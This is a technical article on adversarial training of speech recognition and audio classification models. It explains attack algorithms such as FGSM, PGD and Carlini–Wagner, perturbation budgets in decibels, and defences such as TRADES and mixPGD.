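# Adversarial training of speech recognition and audio classification models

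## Speech recognisers, audio classifiers and the attacks on them

Adversarial training is a way to make machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, an algorithm slightly alters each input to worsen the model's answer as much as possible, and the model learns to give the right answer anyway. The method comes from image recognition. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) presented a fast way to compute the alterations. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) described training as minimising the model's error on inputs that an attacker alters to maximise that error. Researchers applied the method to audio mainly between 2018 and 2023. They tested it on speech recognisers, which turn recordings into text; keyword spotters, which detect a few words, such as the one that wakes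 a voice assistant; and sound classifiers, which label a recording as, say, a siren or a dog.

### From sound wave to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples. Speech software usually takes 16,000 samples a second and stores them either as 16-bit integers (−32,768 to 32,767) or as fractions between −1 and 1. Some recognisers work on the samples directly, but many start from a log-mel spectrogram. To make one, the software cuts the waveform into short frames, measures the energy at each frequency within a frame, pools the frequencies into a few dozen bands on the mel scale, which roughly matches the spacing of pitch in human hearing, and takes logarithms. The result is a grid of energy values, with time along one side and frequency along the other. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (Joshi, Kataria and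 colleagues, 2022) attacks a recogniser that uses 80 bands.

A neural network called the encoder then turns the frames into a more abstract and usually shorter sequence. In *Benchmarking LF-MMI, CTC and RNN-T Criteria for Streaming ASR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) kept one step for every three, four or eight frames, depending on the training method. A decoder converts that sequence into letters or word pieces, which form the transcript.

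A keyword spotter has the same front end as a speech recogniser but outputs a single label instead of a transcript. *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the network receives the spectrogram of someone saying "left" and assigns probabilities to four classes: "right", "left", other speech, and silence or noise. "Left" gets 0.8. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label, which is 0.22 here and would be 2.3 if "left" had got only 0.1. A sound classifier works the same way with other labels. To fool either one, an attacker has to change only one decision, whereas a speech recogniser makes a long chain of decisions and can output a vast number of different sentences.

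Attackers depend on the fact that every step from waveform to loss can be differentiable. This lets them calculate how to adjust each sample of the sound, using the same calculus engineers use to adjust the network's weights. Sometimes they must first rewrite part of the system. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, had to make one recogniser's feature extraction differentiable before they could attack the waveform itself.

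### Three ways to score a transcript

The transcripts in speech training data give the words but not when each letter occurs, so a loss for speech has to account for the missing timing. Attacks on recognisers have mostly used one of three losses, which do this differently.

A network trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC) outputs a probability for each letter and for a "blank" symbol at every frame. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of the word "see" spread over ten frames. One valid path is s, blank, blank, e, e, blank, e, e, blank, blank. Merging the repeats and then deleting the blanks leaves "see", because the blank between the two runs of e's stops them from merging into one. The probability of a path is the product of its ten frame probabilities, and the probability of "see" is the sum of the probabilities of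 all paths that reduce to it. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that sum.

An attention encoder-decoder writes the transcript one symbol at a time, without assigning each symbol to a specific time in the audio. For each symbol, it takes a weighted average of all the encoder's frames, with weights (the "attention") that depend on what it has written so far. Its loss applies the keyword spotter's cross-entropy at each position, taking the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct next symbol, including a final symbol that marks the end.

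Lattice-free maximum mutual information, or lattice-free MMI, belongs to "hybrid" recognisers, which keep some of the machinery of older speech systems. Hadian and Gorin (2021), in *Continual learning using lattice-free MMI for speech recognition*, write its objective as a difference of two terms:

log p(sound | true transcript) − log p(sound | all possible transcripts)

Training increases this quantity, which raises the scores of paths that spell the true transcript and lowers those of all others. The second term cannot be computed by listing sentences, so a compact graph of possible sequences is used in its place. Joshi and colleagues trained and attacked their recogniser with this loss.

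Speech recognisers have since become more varied. The *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) listed 86 models on 27 March 2026, and the open-source ones include CTC and attention decoders, transducers (which extend CTC by conditioning each symbol on the earlier ones) and decoders built from large language models.

### What counts as a successful attack

An adversarial example is an ordinary recording x plus a small perturbation δ that changes the model's output. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular sentence or label chosen by the attacker. Untargeted attacks on speech can deny service by ruining every word, which makes them somewhat more interesting than Carlini and Wagner (2018) suggested in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. They thought such attacks mostly uninteresting because a misspelt word helps an attacker very little.

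Researchers score both kinds with the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. An example from Joshi and colleagues shows why one number is not enough. A speaker says "This is the human ASR output" (ASR is automatic speech recognition). With no attack, the recogniser outputs "Thus is the real ASR output". Two of the six words are wrong, so the clean WER is 33%. The attacker wants "Transfer $1000 from my account", and after the attack the recogniser outputs "Transfer a sand from my account". All six words differ from what the speaker said, so the WER under attack is 100%. Compared with the attacker's five-word target, the output has one substitution and one insertion, so the target WER is 40%.

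A good defence keeps the first two figures low and the third, target WER, high. A high target WER is the easiest of the three to achieve, because even a recogniser that outputs gibberish has one, though it fails to transcribe the speaker. WER can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert any number of extra words. Żelasko and colleagues recorded 486% for one recogniser under a very loud attack.

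For classifiers the usual score is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still labels correctly under a stated attack.

### The attack algorithms

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here f is the model, y the correct answer and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each sample, whether increasing it slightly would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient value, so every sample with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget, which is the most any one value may change. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired answer and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for that answer.

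Such tiny steps matter because there are so many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a linear model. If the input has n values and the weights have average size m, moving every value by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by ε·m·n. The shift grows with the length of the input, and ten seconds of speech at the usual sampling rate has 160,000 values. However, the linear model only partly explains attacks on speech recognisers. Carlini and Wagner found that a single step could garble a transcript but could not produce a chosen one, because the loss for the target transcript fell at first and then flattened out.

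Projected gradient descent (PGD), the method Mądry and colleagues made standard, takes many smaller steps and looks at the gradient afresh each time:

δᵢ₊₁ = clip_ε( δᵢ + α · sign(∇ L(f(x + δᵢ), y)) )

The step size is α, and clipping limits the change to each sample to ±ε. As with FGSM, a targeted version uses the target in place of the correct output and reverses the sign. The number in names such as PGD-7 and PGD-500 is the number of steps. Some versions limit the perturbation's total energy instead of its largest value.

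Extra steps made attacks much stronger against an undefended recogniser that Joshi and colleagues tested at a fixed ε of 0.01, using 100 recordings from LibriSpeech, a standard corpus of read audiobooks. WER rose from 4.5% on clean audio to 12% under FGSM, 64% under PGD-7 and 98% under PGD-500. All three attacks were targeted, but the target WER stayed above 90% with FGSM and PGD-7, so in practice they only garbled the text. PGD-500 brought the target WER down to 41%. A claim of robustness at "epsilon 0.01" therefore means very little unless it specifies the attack and its number of steps.

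PGD is still the workhorse. Among its test attacks, *TransferBreaker* (2026), which proposes a defence for fine-tuned recognisers, includes a version with 1,000 steps.

The Carlini–Wagner attack turns the problem round. Instead of fixing a budget and seeing how much damage fits inside it, the attacker looks for the quietest perturbation that produces the chosen sentence, by minimising

‖δ‖² + c · L(f(x + δ), target)

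with a cap on how loud δ may be. The constant c sets how much success matters relative to quietness. Whenever the attack succeeds, the attacker lowers the cap and carries on, until no solution turns up. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000 steps, which took about an hour per example on one graphics card of the time. They tried ten wrong sentences on each of 100 recordings, and DeepSpeech, an early open recogniser, produced the wanted sentence every time. Their examples did not survive being played through a loudspeaker.

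AutoAttack is a test suite for models that output a single label. Croce and Hein (2020) built it, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, because many published defences had looked strong only against badly tuned attacks. The suite combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size, FAB, which looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the label, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. On more than 50 image classifiers, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by over ten percentage points. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark.

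### What the attacker knows

All the gradient attacks above are white-box, meaning the attacker has the model's weights. If the system also has a defence, such as a filter in front of the recogniser, the proper test is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker also knows the defence and computes gradients through both the defence and the model.

Żelasko and colleagues tested a version of DeepSpeech that they had trained with added noise and defended with a vocoder, a network that rebuilds the speech from its spectrogram and removes some of the perturbation. Under their strongest attack, the word error rate (WER) was 37% when the attackers ignored the vocoder and 98% when they computed gradients through it too. The WER measured against the attackers' chosen sentence stayed at 93%, so the attack still failed to produce that sentence.

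A transferred attack needs less access to the target model, because the attacker computes the perturbation on another model, perhaps a public one, and then plays it to the target. In the same experiments, targeted perturbations made for DeepSpeech raised a transformer recogniser's WER from 4% on clean audio to 18%. Those made for the transformer raised DeepSpeech's WER to 81%, which Żelasko and colleagues attribute partly to these perturbations being louder. Neither set made the other model output the target sentence. Self-supervised pretraining, in which a model first learns from unlabelled audio, later made transferred attacks more serious.

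### How loud is epsilon?

Epsilon limits each sample, and listeners do not hear individual samples. A more natural measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(RMS of the speech ÷ RMS of the perturbation)

RMS, the root mean square, is a kind of average size of the samples. Each extra 20 dB makes the perturbation ten times smaller. (Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, print the formula with the 20 inside the logarithm, evidently a slip, since their formula for the budget has it in the right place.)

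For speech on the −1 to 1 scale with an RMS of 0.06, a perturbation that uses its whole budget on every sample has an RMS equal to ε. At ε = 0.01, the ratio of speech RMS to perturbation RMS is 6 and the SNR is about 16 dB. At ε = 0.001, the ratio is 60 and the SNR is about 36 dB. Olivier and Raj suggest 20 dB as a rough threshold for noise that does not disturb comprehension and 30 to 40 dB for noise that nobody notices. The table compares these thresholds with the five budgets that Joshi and colleagues and Żelasko and colleagues both used.

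| Epsilon | SNR at full budget | Against Olivier and Raj's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 56 dB | well past "imperceptible" |
| 0.001 | 36 dB | in the "imperceptible" range |
| 0.01 | 16 dB | a little too loud to be "acceptable" |
| 0.1 | −4 dB | noise stronger than the speech |
| 0.2 | −10 dB | noise over three times the speech in amplitude |

These figures are worst cases, because a perturbation that leaves part of its budget unused is quieter. But halving the speech level lowers every figure by 6 dB. Some researchers therefore fix the SNR and set the budget for each recording to match, as Olivier and Raj did for one form of PGD. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) and *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) do the same, the second at SNRs from 0 to 40 dB.

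The thresholds are approximate, as Olivier and Raj acknowledge. *SirenAttack* (2019) cites the recording industry's international federation for 20 dB as the minimum for noise to be imperceptible, a more generous reading of the same number. An average over a whole recording also doesn't show where the noise falls, and in a pause there is no speech to cover it. One attack tested in *TransferBreaker* concentrates its noise on the stretches where someone is talking.

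Listening tests disagree on whether people can hear adversarial attacks, so "imperceptible" is best read as a label for a kind of attack rather than a finding about what listeners hear. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 listeners judged 82% of the original recordings clean, but only 14% of those with a basic attack and 36% of those with an attack shaped to hide below the threshold of hearing. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), listeners who compared original and attacked recordings side by side normally rated the original higher. But in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025), which tested attacks on noise-removal models, 15 audio and multimedia researchers with good equipment did little better than chance at telling attacked from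 clean speech.

The same epsilon can mean different loudness in two papers, because researchers scale their inputs differently. A budget of 0.01 on the −1 to 1 scale is about 328 on the 16-bit scale that Carlini and Wagner used. Their decibel measure also differs from SNR because it compares the peaks of the perturbation and the speech rather than their average power. For speech with an RMS of 0.06 and a peak of 0.5, a perturbation of ±0.01 at every sample would be −34 dB on their scale and 16 dB as an SNR.

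Attacks on audio classifiers often alter the spectrogram rather than the waveform. Keyword spotters commonly rescale their log-energy features to a standard deviation of one, so an epsilon of 0.01 is a hundredth of a standard deviation and has no fixed equivalent in sound. Converting the altered spectrogram back into audio does not always show how much the attack changed the sound. In *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2019), audio rebuilt from spectrograms without phase information (the timing of the waves within each frame) had an SNR below 20 dB even before an attack, and the reconstruction noise masked the perturbation.

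## How adversarial training works, step by step

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. As a formula, the objective that Mądry and colleagues set for the weights θ is:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The average is over recordings x and their correct labels or transcripts y. S is the set of allowed perturbations, usually every δ that changes no audio sample by more than ε. Finding the maximum means attacking the current model, and finding the minimum means training it as usual on the perturbed recordings. Joshi and colleagues used this objective for a speech recogniser, with lattice-free MMI as the loss. Their training attack was untargeted, meaning it increased the loss on the true transcript, but their test attacks tried to make the model output chosen sentences.

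If the loss is small at the worst perturbation in S, it is small at all of them, and no allowed attack can succeed. This guarantee requires finding the exact worst case, which nobody can do for a neural network, so adversarial training relies on the training attack coming close to it. Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that it does. They ran PGD on single images from 100,000 random starting points each, and although the runs ended in different places, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This result may not carry over to speech, because those images had at most about 3,000 values and one second of speech has 16,000.

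### One training step

To train a keyword spotter on one-second audio clips, the training program draws a batch of, for example, 32 clips with their labels. It holds the weights fixed, runs the clips through the network and computes the loss. Backpropagation normally stops at the first layer's weights, but here it continues to the input, which gives a gradient for each of the 16,000 samples in each clip. The program shifts every sample slightly in the direction that raises the loss and keeps the total change to each sample within ±ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient and repeats the shift several times.

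Next, the program holds the altered clips fixed, computes their loss against the original labels (a distorted "left" is still labeled "left") and updates the weights to lower it. It then discards the perturbations and computes a new one each time a clip comes up again, because the weights have changed and the old perturbation may no longer be very effective.

With FGSM, the loop looks like this:

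```
for each batch (x, y):
    g = gradient of L(f(x), y) with respect to x
    x_adv = x + ε · sign(g)
    update the weights to lower L(f(x_adv), y)
```

With PGD-k, it gains an inner loop:

```
for each batch (x, y):
    δ = random values between −ε and ε     (or zeros)
    repeat k times:
        g = gradient of L(f(x + δ), y) with respect to δ
        δ = δ + α · sign(g)
        δ = clip(δ, −ε, ε)
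    update the weights to lower L(f(x + δ), y)
```

Joshi and colleagues trained with k = 7 attack steps. Their step size α was a fifth of ε, so five steps in the same direction can move the perturbation of a sample from zero to its limit, leaving two steps for corrections. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, and these passes are the method's main computational load.

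The weight update treats the perturbation as a constant, although changing the weights would also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for most neural networks. Mądry and colleagues relied on the theorem anyway, and the loss on altered images fell steadily during training.

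The network also has to be large enough to learn the harder task. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks learned only to give every image the same label, even though they could learn to classify unaltered images well.

### A linear example

A linear classifier shows what the attack takes away and what training can do about it. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the model computes a score w·x + b. The margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the model is right. Take four input values and these numbers:

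- weights w = (0.5, −1, 2, −0.5), with b = 0
- input x = (0.4, −0.2, 0.3, 0.2), with label +1
- budget ε = 0.1

The score is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.9. To lower it as much as possible, an attacker moves each value by 0.1 against the sign of its weight, which gives (0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.3). The new score is 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.5. The score has fallen by 0.4, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.1 × (0.5 + 1 + 2 + 0.5). No other perturbation limited to 0.1 per value lowers the score further, because each value has already moved as far as allowed in its most harmful direction. FGSM therefore finds the exact worst case for a linear model in one step.

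This lets Goodfellow and colleagues write adversarial training of such a model without any attack in it. The usual logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), and the adversarial version is

log(1 + e^(−(margin − ε·Σ|wᵢ|)))

In the example, the loss rises from 0.34 to 0.47. Training can lower it by shrinking weights that contribute little to the margin, or by widening the margin. The formula resembles L1 regularisation, a standard method that adds a multiple of Σ|wᵢ| to the loss. But the penalty here shrinks as the margin grows, while L1 regularisation applies its full penalty however confident the model is. At a margin of 10, reducing the margin by 0.4 raises the loss by about 0.00002.

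This loss of margin is the ε·m·n shift described earlier, so it grows with the length of the input. With weights of average size 0.01 and an ε of 0.001, one second of audio can lose 0.16 of margin, and ten seconds can lose 1.6. A longer recording may also contain more evidence for the right answer, but the speech matches the signs of only some of the weights, while the perturbation matches them all. Speech recognisers are not single linear sums, and each of their decisions depends mostly on nearby audio, so the relevant length is often shorter than the whole recording.

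Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less than the attack does, because its effects on individual samples mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.01, noise of ±0.001 on 160,000 samples typically shifts the score by 0.001 × 0.01 × √160,000 = 0.004, which is 400 times less than the attack. Training on random noise also helps less than training on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a network for handwritten digits with FGSM at a fixed ε. It misread 89% of the altered digits after ordinary training and 86% after training with random steps of ±ε, while a larger version trained on FGSM examples misread 18%. *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (Sun, Yeh and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar comparison on speech with everyday noise and no attacker. The recogniser's average WER was 9.7% without extra examples, 9.5% with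 random steps and 8.5% with FGSM steps of the same size.

### What goes into a batch

Mądry and colleagues trained only on altered inputs, but many others have mixed in clean ones to preserve accuracy on clean data. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and altered versions of each image equal weight in the loss. Sun and colleagues updated their speech recogniser twice per batch, first on the clean features and then on the altered ones.

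Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with altered versions and gave each altered image a weight of 0.3, so altered images carried 23% of the total weight in the loss. They found it important to mix altered and unaltered images in each batch because their network used batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values using statistics of the current batch.

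Researchers also differ on when to begin adversarial training. Kurakin and colleagues trained on clean images for the first 10,000 steps, mainly so that they could reuse one partly trained model in many experiments. Longer delays reduced accuracy on heavily altered images by up to four percentage points. Joshi and colleagues started from a fully trained recogniser because adversarial training from scratch had trouble converging.

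### Fixed or sampled epsilon

A model trained at one ε may not resist attacks at another. Kurakin and colleagues found that with a fixed ε their networks became robust only to that value, so they drew a new ε for every image, favouring small values. Joshi and colleagues also sampled ε, log-uniformly between 0.0001 and 0.02, so half the draws fall below about 0.0014. For speech with an RMS of 0.06, this range corresponds to SNRs from about 56 dB down to about 10 dB.

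Mądry and colleagues kept ε fixed and did not have this problem. Their networks did at least as well at smaller budgets as at the one used in training, probably because they used a different attack. Kurakin and colleagues trained with single steps of size ε, which changed every pixel by exactly ±ε, so with a fixed ε the network was never trained on a smaller change. Mądry and colleagues used PGD with a random start, which can change a pixel by any amount within the budget. Sampling ε therefore matters most for one-step training, though it also keeps training from focusing entirely on the loudest perturbations.

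### Why one-step training can fail

A network trained on FGSM examples can look robust and have almost no protection against PGD. Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020) showed this for audio in *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training*. Their model identified which of 251 people was reading aloud, and the attacks altered the waveform by at most 0.002, for an SNR of about 30 dB. After FGSM training, the model got 57% of recordings right under FGSM but only 10% under PGD-40. After PGD-10 training, it got 89% right under FGSM and 76% under PGD-40. Accuracy on clean audio was 98% after FGSM training and 97% after PGD-10 training, so testing on clean audio would not have revealed the problem.

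Label leaking is one known cause of misleading scores. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, using a rule so simple that a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues noticed this when their networks classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. The effect disappeared when they used a multi-step attack or one that did not use the correct label.

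Label leaking cannot be the full explanation, though. In their main experiments, Kurakin and colleagues trained with a one-step attack that used the least likely label instead of the correct one. At their largest budget, the network classified 74% of images correctly under that attack but only 1.5% under its many-step version.

The deeper problem is that FGSM measures the slope of the loss at the clean input and assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the edge of the budget. A network can therefore learn a curved loss surface where the loss is low at the one point where FGSM lands and high elsewhere. The assumption is also doubtful in itself, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks bend more often along the FGSM direction than along random directions.

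In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found a partial remedy that needs little extra computation. They trained image classifiers with FGSM and tested them with PGD-50. A classifier whose training perturbations started from zero got 0% right. One whose perturbations started from random values within the budget got 44%, compared with 51% for a classifier trained with PGD-7 on a similar fast schedule. But when they doubled the step size to 2ε, so that every value landed on the edge of the budget again, accuracy fell back to 0%, a collapse they called catastrophic overfitting.

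*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter on average, and a linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over a short distance. With a step of size ε followed by clipping, the average energy of the perturbation is two-thirds of the maximum. The paper also tested whether random starts help by making the perturbations more varied. It ran PGD training with every perturbation value pushed to +ε or −ε, which removes the variety. The classifier was as robust as with ordinary PGD training (50.6% against 50.5%), so variety does not explain the benefit.

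If that is right, random starts should help less at large budgets and in long training runs, and they did. At double the budget, the random-start classifier scored 22% under PGD and the PGD-trained one scored 31%. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), random starts delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th, but did not prevent it.

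At very small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to work, as Mądry and colleagues pointed out. This fits the speech results in *mixPGD* (Huq, Zhang and Hu, 2023), where, at an ε of only 0.00004, an FGSM-trained recogniser held up about as well under PGD-100 as a PGD-trained one. One-step training can therefore be useful, but anyone who uses it has to test the model against a many-step attack.

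### TRADES

Ordinary adversarial training has one loss for two jobs: getting the answer right and keeping it stable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated them. An input counts as a robust error if any allowed perturbation makes the model wrong. Either the model was already wrong on the clean input, or it was right but a decision boundary lies close enough for a perturbation to cross. The two cases cannot overlap, so

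robust error = clean error + boundary error

These are counts of right and wrong answers, and counts have no useful gradients, so training needs smooth substitutes. For clean error, Zhang and colleagues used the ordinary loss on the clean input. For boundary error, they used the largest change in the model's prediction that an allowed perturbation can cause. The result is the TRADES loss:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of D(f(x), f(x + δ))

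D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes out. If p is the probabilities for the clean input and q is those for the altered input, one common form is the sum of p·log(p/q) over the labels. Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ where the formula here has β.

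Suppose a keyword spotter gives the correct label, "left", a probability of 0.8, "right" 0.1 and two other labels 0.05 each. After the attack, "left" has 0.5, "right" has 0.4 and the other two are unchanged. The loss in ordinary adversarial training would be −log 0.5 = 0.69. The TRADES loss is 0.22 for the clean prediction plus β times the divergence between the clean and attacked predictions, which is 0.24. The total is 0.46 if β is 1 and 1.65 if β is 6. Zhang and colleagues used both β values in their main experiments.

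β sets the exchange rate between accuracy and robustness. As Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a set of small photographs, robust accuracy rose from 27% to 51% and clean accuracy fell from 91% to 82%. They also constructed a toy problem in which the conflict is unavoidable. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label flips every ε along the line, so every point is within reach of the opposite label. A perfect classifier makes no clean errors, but an attacker can fool it every time. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, attack or no attack. Real words are not packed together like that, so the example proves that a trade-off can exist, without showing how large it is for speech.

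The attack cannot start from the clean input, because the two predictions are identical there, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a little random noise first. The formula's second term does not contain the label y, so training can apply it to unlabelled data, which is useful for audio because transcripts are expensive.

*VIC-KD* (Guimarães, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) applied TRADES to keyword spotting, both on its own and as part of a method that uses large models to help train small ones. For that method, the researchers altered one-second clips in ten steps of 0.0003, limiting the total change to 0.0015, which is an SNR of about 32 dB for speech with an RMS of 0.06.

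### Feature scattering and mixPGD

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, generated adversarial examples without using labels, to avoid label leaking and to stop the attack from pushing every input towards the nearest decision boundary. Feature scattering alters a whole batch at once so that the network's outputs for the altered batch, taken as a group, are as far as possible from its outputs for the clean batch.

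The distance between the groups comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods at the least total cost. The cost of matching clean input i with altered input j is one minus the cosine of the angle between their output vectors, so outputs that point the same way cost nothing. The algorithm then finds the cheapest way to match the groups:

distance = min over T of Σ Tᵢⱼ · Cᵢⱼ

C holds the cost of matching each clean input i with each altered input j, and T gives the amount of i to match with j. Every input must be matched in full.

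Suppose two recordings differ from their own altered versions by 0.3 and 0.1, and from each other's altered versions by 0.9 and 0.8. With equal weight on each recording, the average difference is 0.2 when each is matched with its own altered version and 0.85 when the matches are crossed. The distance between the two groups is the smaller average, 0.2. If an attack made each recording look to the network exactly like the other, both would get the wrong label, but the distance would be zero because the crossed matches would be identical. Feature scattering therefore doesn't favor such a swap. It favors changes that move the group as a whole somewhere new, which may add variety to the training data but may also miss the most harmful perturbations.

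After the attack, the weight update uses the labels as usual. This departs from the min-max objective because the attack raises the transport distance, while the update lowers a different quantity, the classification loss.

Training on these label-free perturbations alone protected Pal and colleagues' speaker recogniser less well than PGD-10 training, with 53% accuracy under a PGD-40 attack compared with 76%. Pal and colleagues then created perturbations that jointly maximised the cross-entropy loss, the transport distance, and a margin loss that favours the strongest wrong speaker over the right one. Training on these raised accuracy to 79%, about three points above PGD-10 training, so most of the protection came from attacks that used the labels.

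Huq and colleagues' mixPGD applies a similar mixture to speech recognition. Its attack maximises the CTC loss plus β times the optimal-transport distance between the recogniser's predictions on clean and altered speech, with β set to 1:

```
for each batch (x, y):
    x_adv = x + small Gaussian noise
    repeat k times:
        J = CTC(f(x_adv), y) + β · OT(f(x), f(x_adv))
        x_adv = x_adv + step · sign(gradient of J with respect to x_adv)
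    update the weights to lower CTC(f(x_adv), y)
```

The optimal transport term affects only the attack, and training updates the weights using only the CTC loss on the altered speech. This differs from TRADES, where the training loss includes a penalty for changed predictions. Huq and colleagues also tried KL divergence in place of optimal transport, but it gave less protection.

The published description of mixPGD is unclear on details that matter when comparing it with other methods. The update formula has a step of size ε and no clipping, but the text gives a step of ε/4 and calls ε the maximum perturbation. The starting noise has a standard deviation of 0.0001, two and a half times the ε of 0.00004, so without clipping the attack would start outside that maximum. The paper also doesn't specify whether ε limits the waveform or the mel spectrogram that the recogniser takes as input. If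 ε limits a waveform on the −1 to 1 scale, it is barely more than one step of a 16-bit recording, which would make the attack far weaker than most others on speech.

### Waveform, spectrogram or hidden layer

The loops above work for any input that has gradients, so a researcher must choose where to add the perturbation. Joshi et al. and Pal et al. added it to the waveform. Their gradients pass back through the step that computes the spectrogram, and the perturbed input is always playable audio.

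Adversarial training can also perturb a hidden layer. However, Goodfellow and colleagues found that if the layer's values have no upper limit, the network learns to make them very large, so a perturbation of fixed size has little effect. They concluded that perturbing the input was usually better.

Sun and colleagues altered their recogniser's input features. In one experiment, they moved each of the 40 mel-band energies in every frame up or down by 0.3. Altering the features avoids computing gradients through the spectrogram, but it changes what ε limits. With log-spectrogram values, ε limits the relative change in each band rather than the absolute change in each waveform sample. If the features are natural logarithms of energy, adding 0.3 multiplies the energy by 1.35, however loud the sound is.

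A small change to the waveform can be a large change to the features, and vice versa. Adding faint noise with energy 0.0001 to a loud band with energy 1 raises the logarithm of the band's energy by 0.0001. Adding the same noise to a quiet band with energy 0.000001 multiplies its energy by about 101 and raises the logarithm by 4.6, about 15 times the limit of 0.3. Training on changes of ±0.3 therefore doesn't cover the changes that a quiet waveform attack can make in a pause. It does cover changes to loud passages that only a much noisier waveform attack could produce. This mismatch matters little for Sun and colleagues, who wanted better recognition of noisy speech, but it matters for anyone defending against an attacker who has to send sound.

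An altered spectrogram may also match no sound at all. Neighbouring frames overlap, so a change to one frame's audio affects the next. A common setting uses frames of 400 samples that start every 160 samples. A full spectrogram then has 201 magnitudes for every 160 new samples. Because there are more magnitudes than samples, most grids of numbers are not the spectrogram of any sound. Mel spectrograms have fewer bands and so are less constrained, but their overlapping frames still depend on each other. Sun and colleagues' recogniser received each frame along with its neighbours in a window of 11 frames. Each frame therefore appeared in up to 11 training examples, and FGSM could raise a value in one example and lower the same value in another.

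Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, tested whether an attack on spectrograms still works after the spectrograms are converted to sound. They trained a network to distinguish the words "up", "down", "left" and "right", and it classified 99% of clean test clips correctly. They attacked its spectrograms with 200 steps of PGD, limiting the size of the change (the square root of the sum of squares) to 50. Then they converted each altered spectrogram to a waveform with the Griffin–Lim algorithm. Because a magnitude spectrogram has no phases, the algorithm starts with guessed phases and builds a waveform. It then computes that waveform's spectrogram, keeps the phases, restores the altered spectrogram's magnitudes, and repeats the process. The final waveform's spectrogram is close to the altered one, but not necessarily identical.

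Pintor and colleagues computed new spectrograms from those waveforms and gave them to the network, which got every one wrong. So a spectrogram attack can work as real audio even if no waveform matches it exactly. The budget of 50 applies to their spectrogram scale and doesn't translate into decibels. They describe the sounds as perfectly recognisable to a human, meaning a listener could still tell the word, though the noise may have been audible. Their network had no adversarial training, so the experiment doesn't show how well training on altered spectrograms protects against altered sound.

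## What it costs on long recordings

Ordinary training runs each batch through the network once forward and once backward, then updates the weights. PGD-k adds k more pairs of passes before that update, for a total of k + 1, because each attack step needs a new gradient. PGD-7 should therefore take about eight times as much compute as ordinary training, PGD-10 eleven times and FGSM twice.

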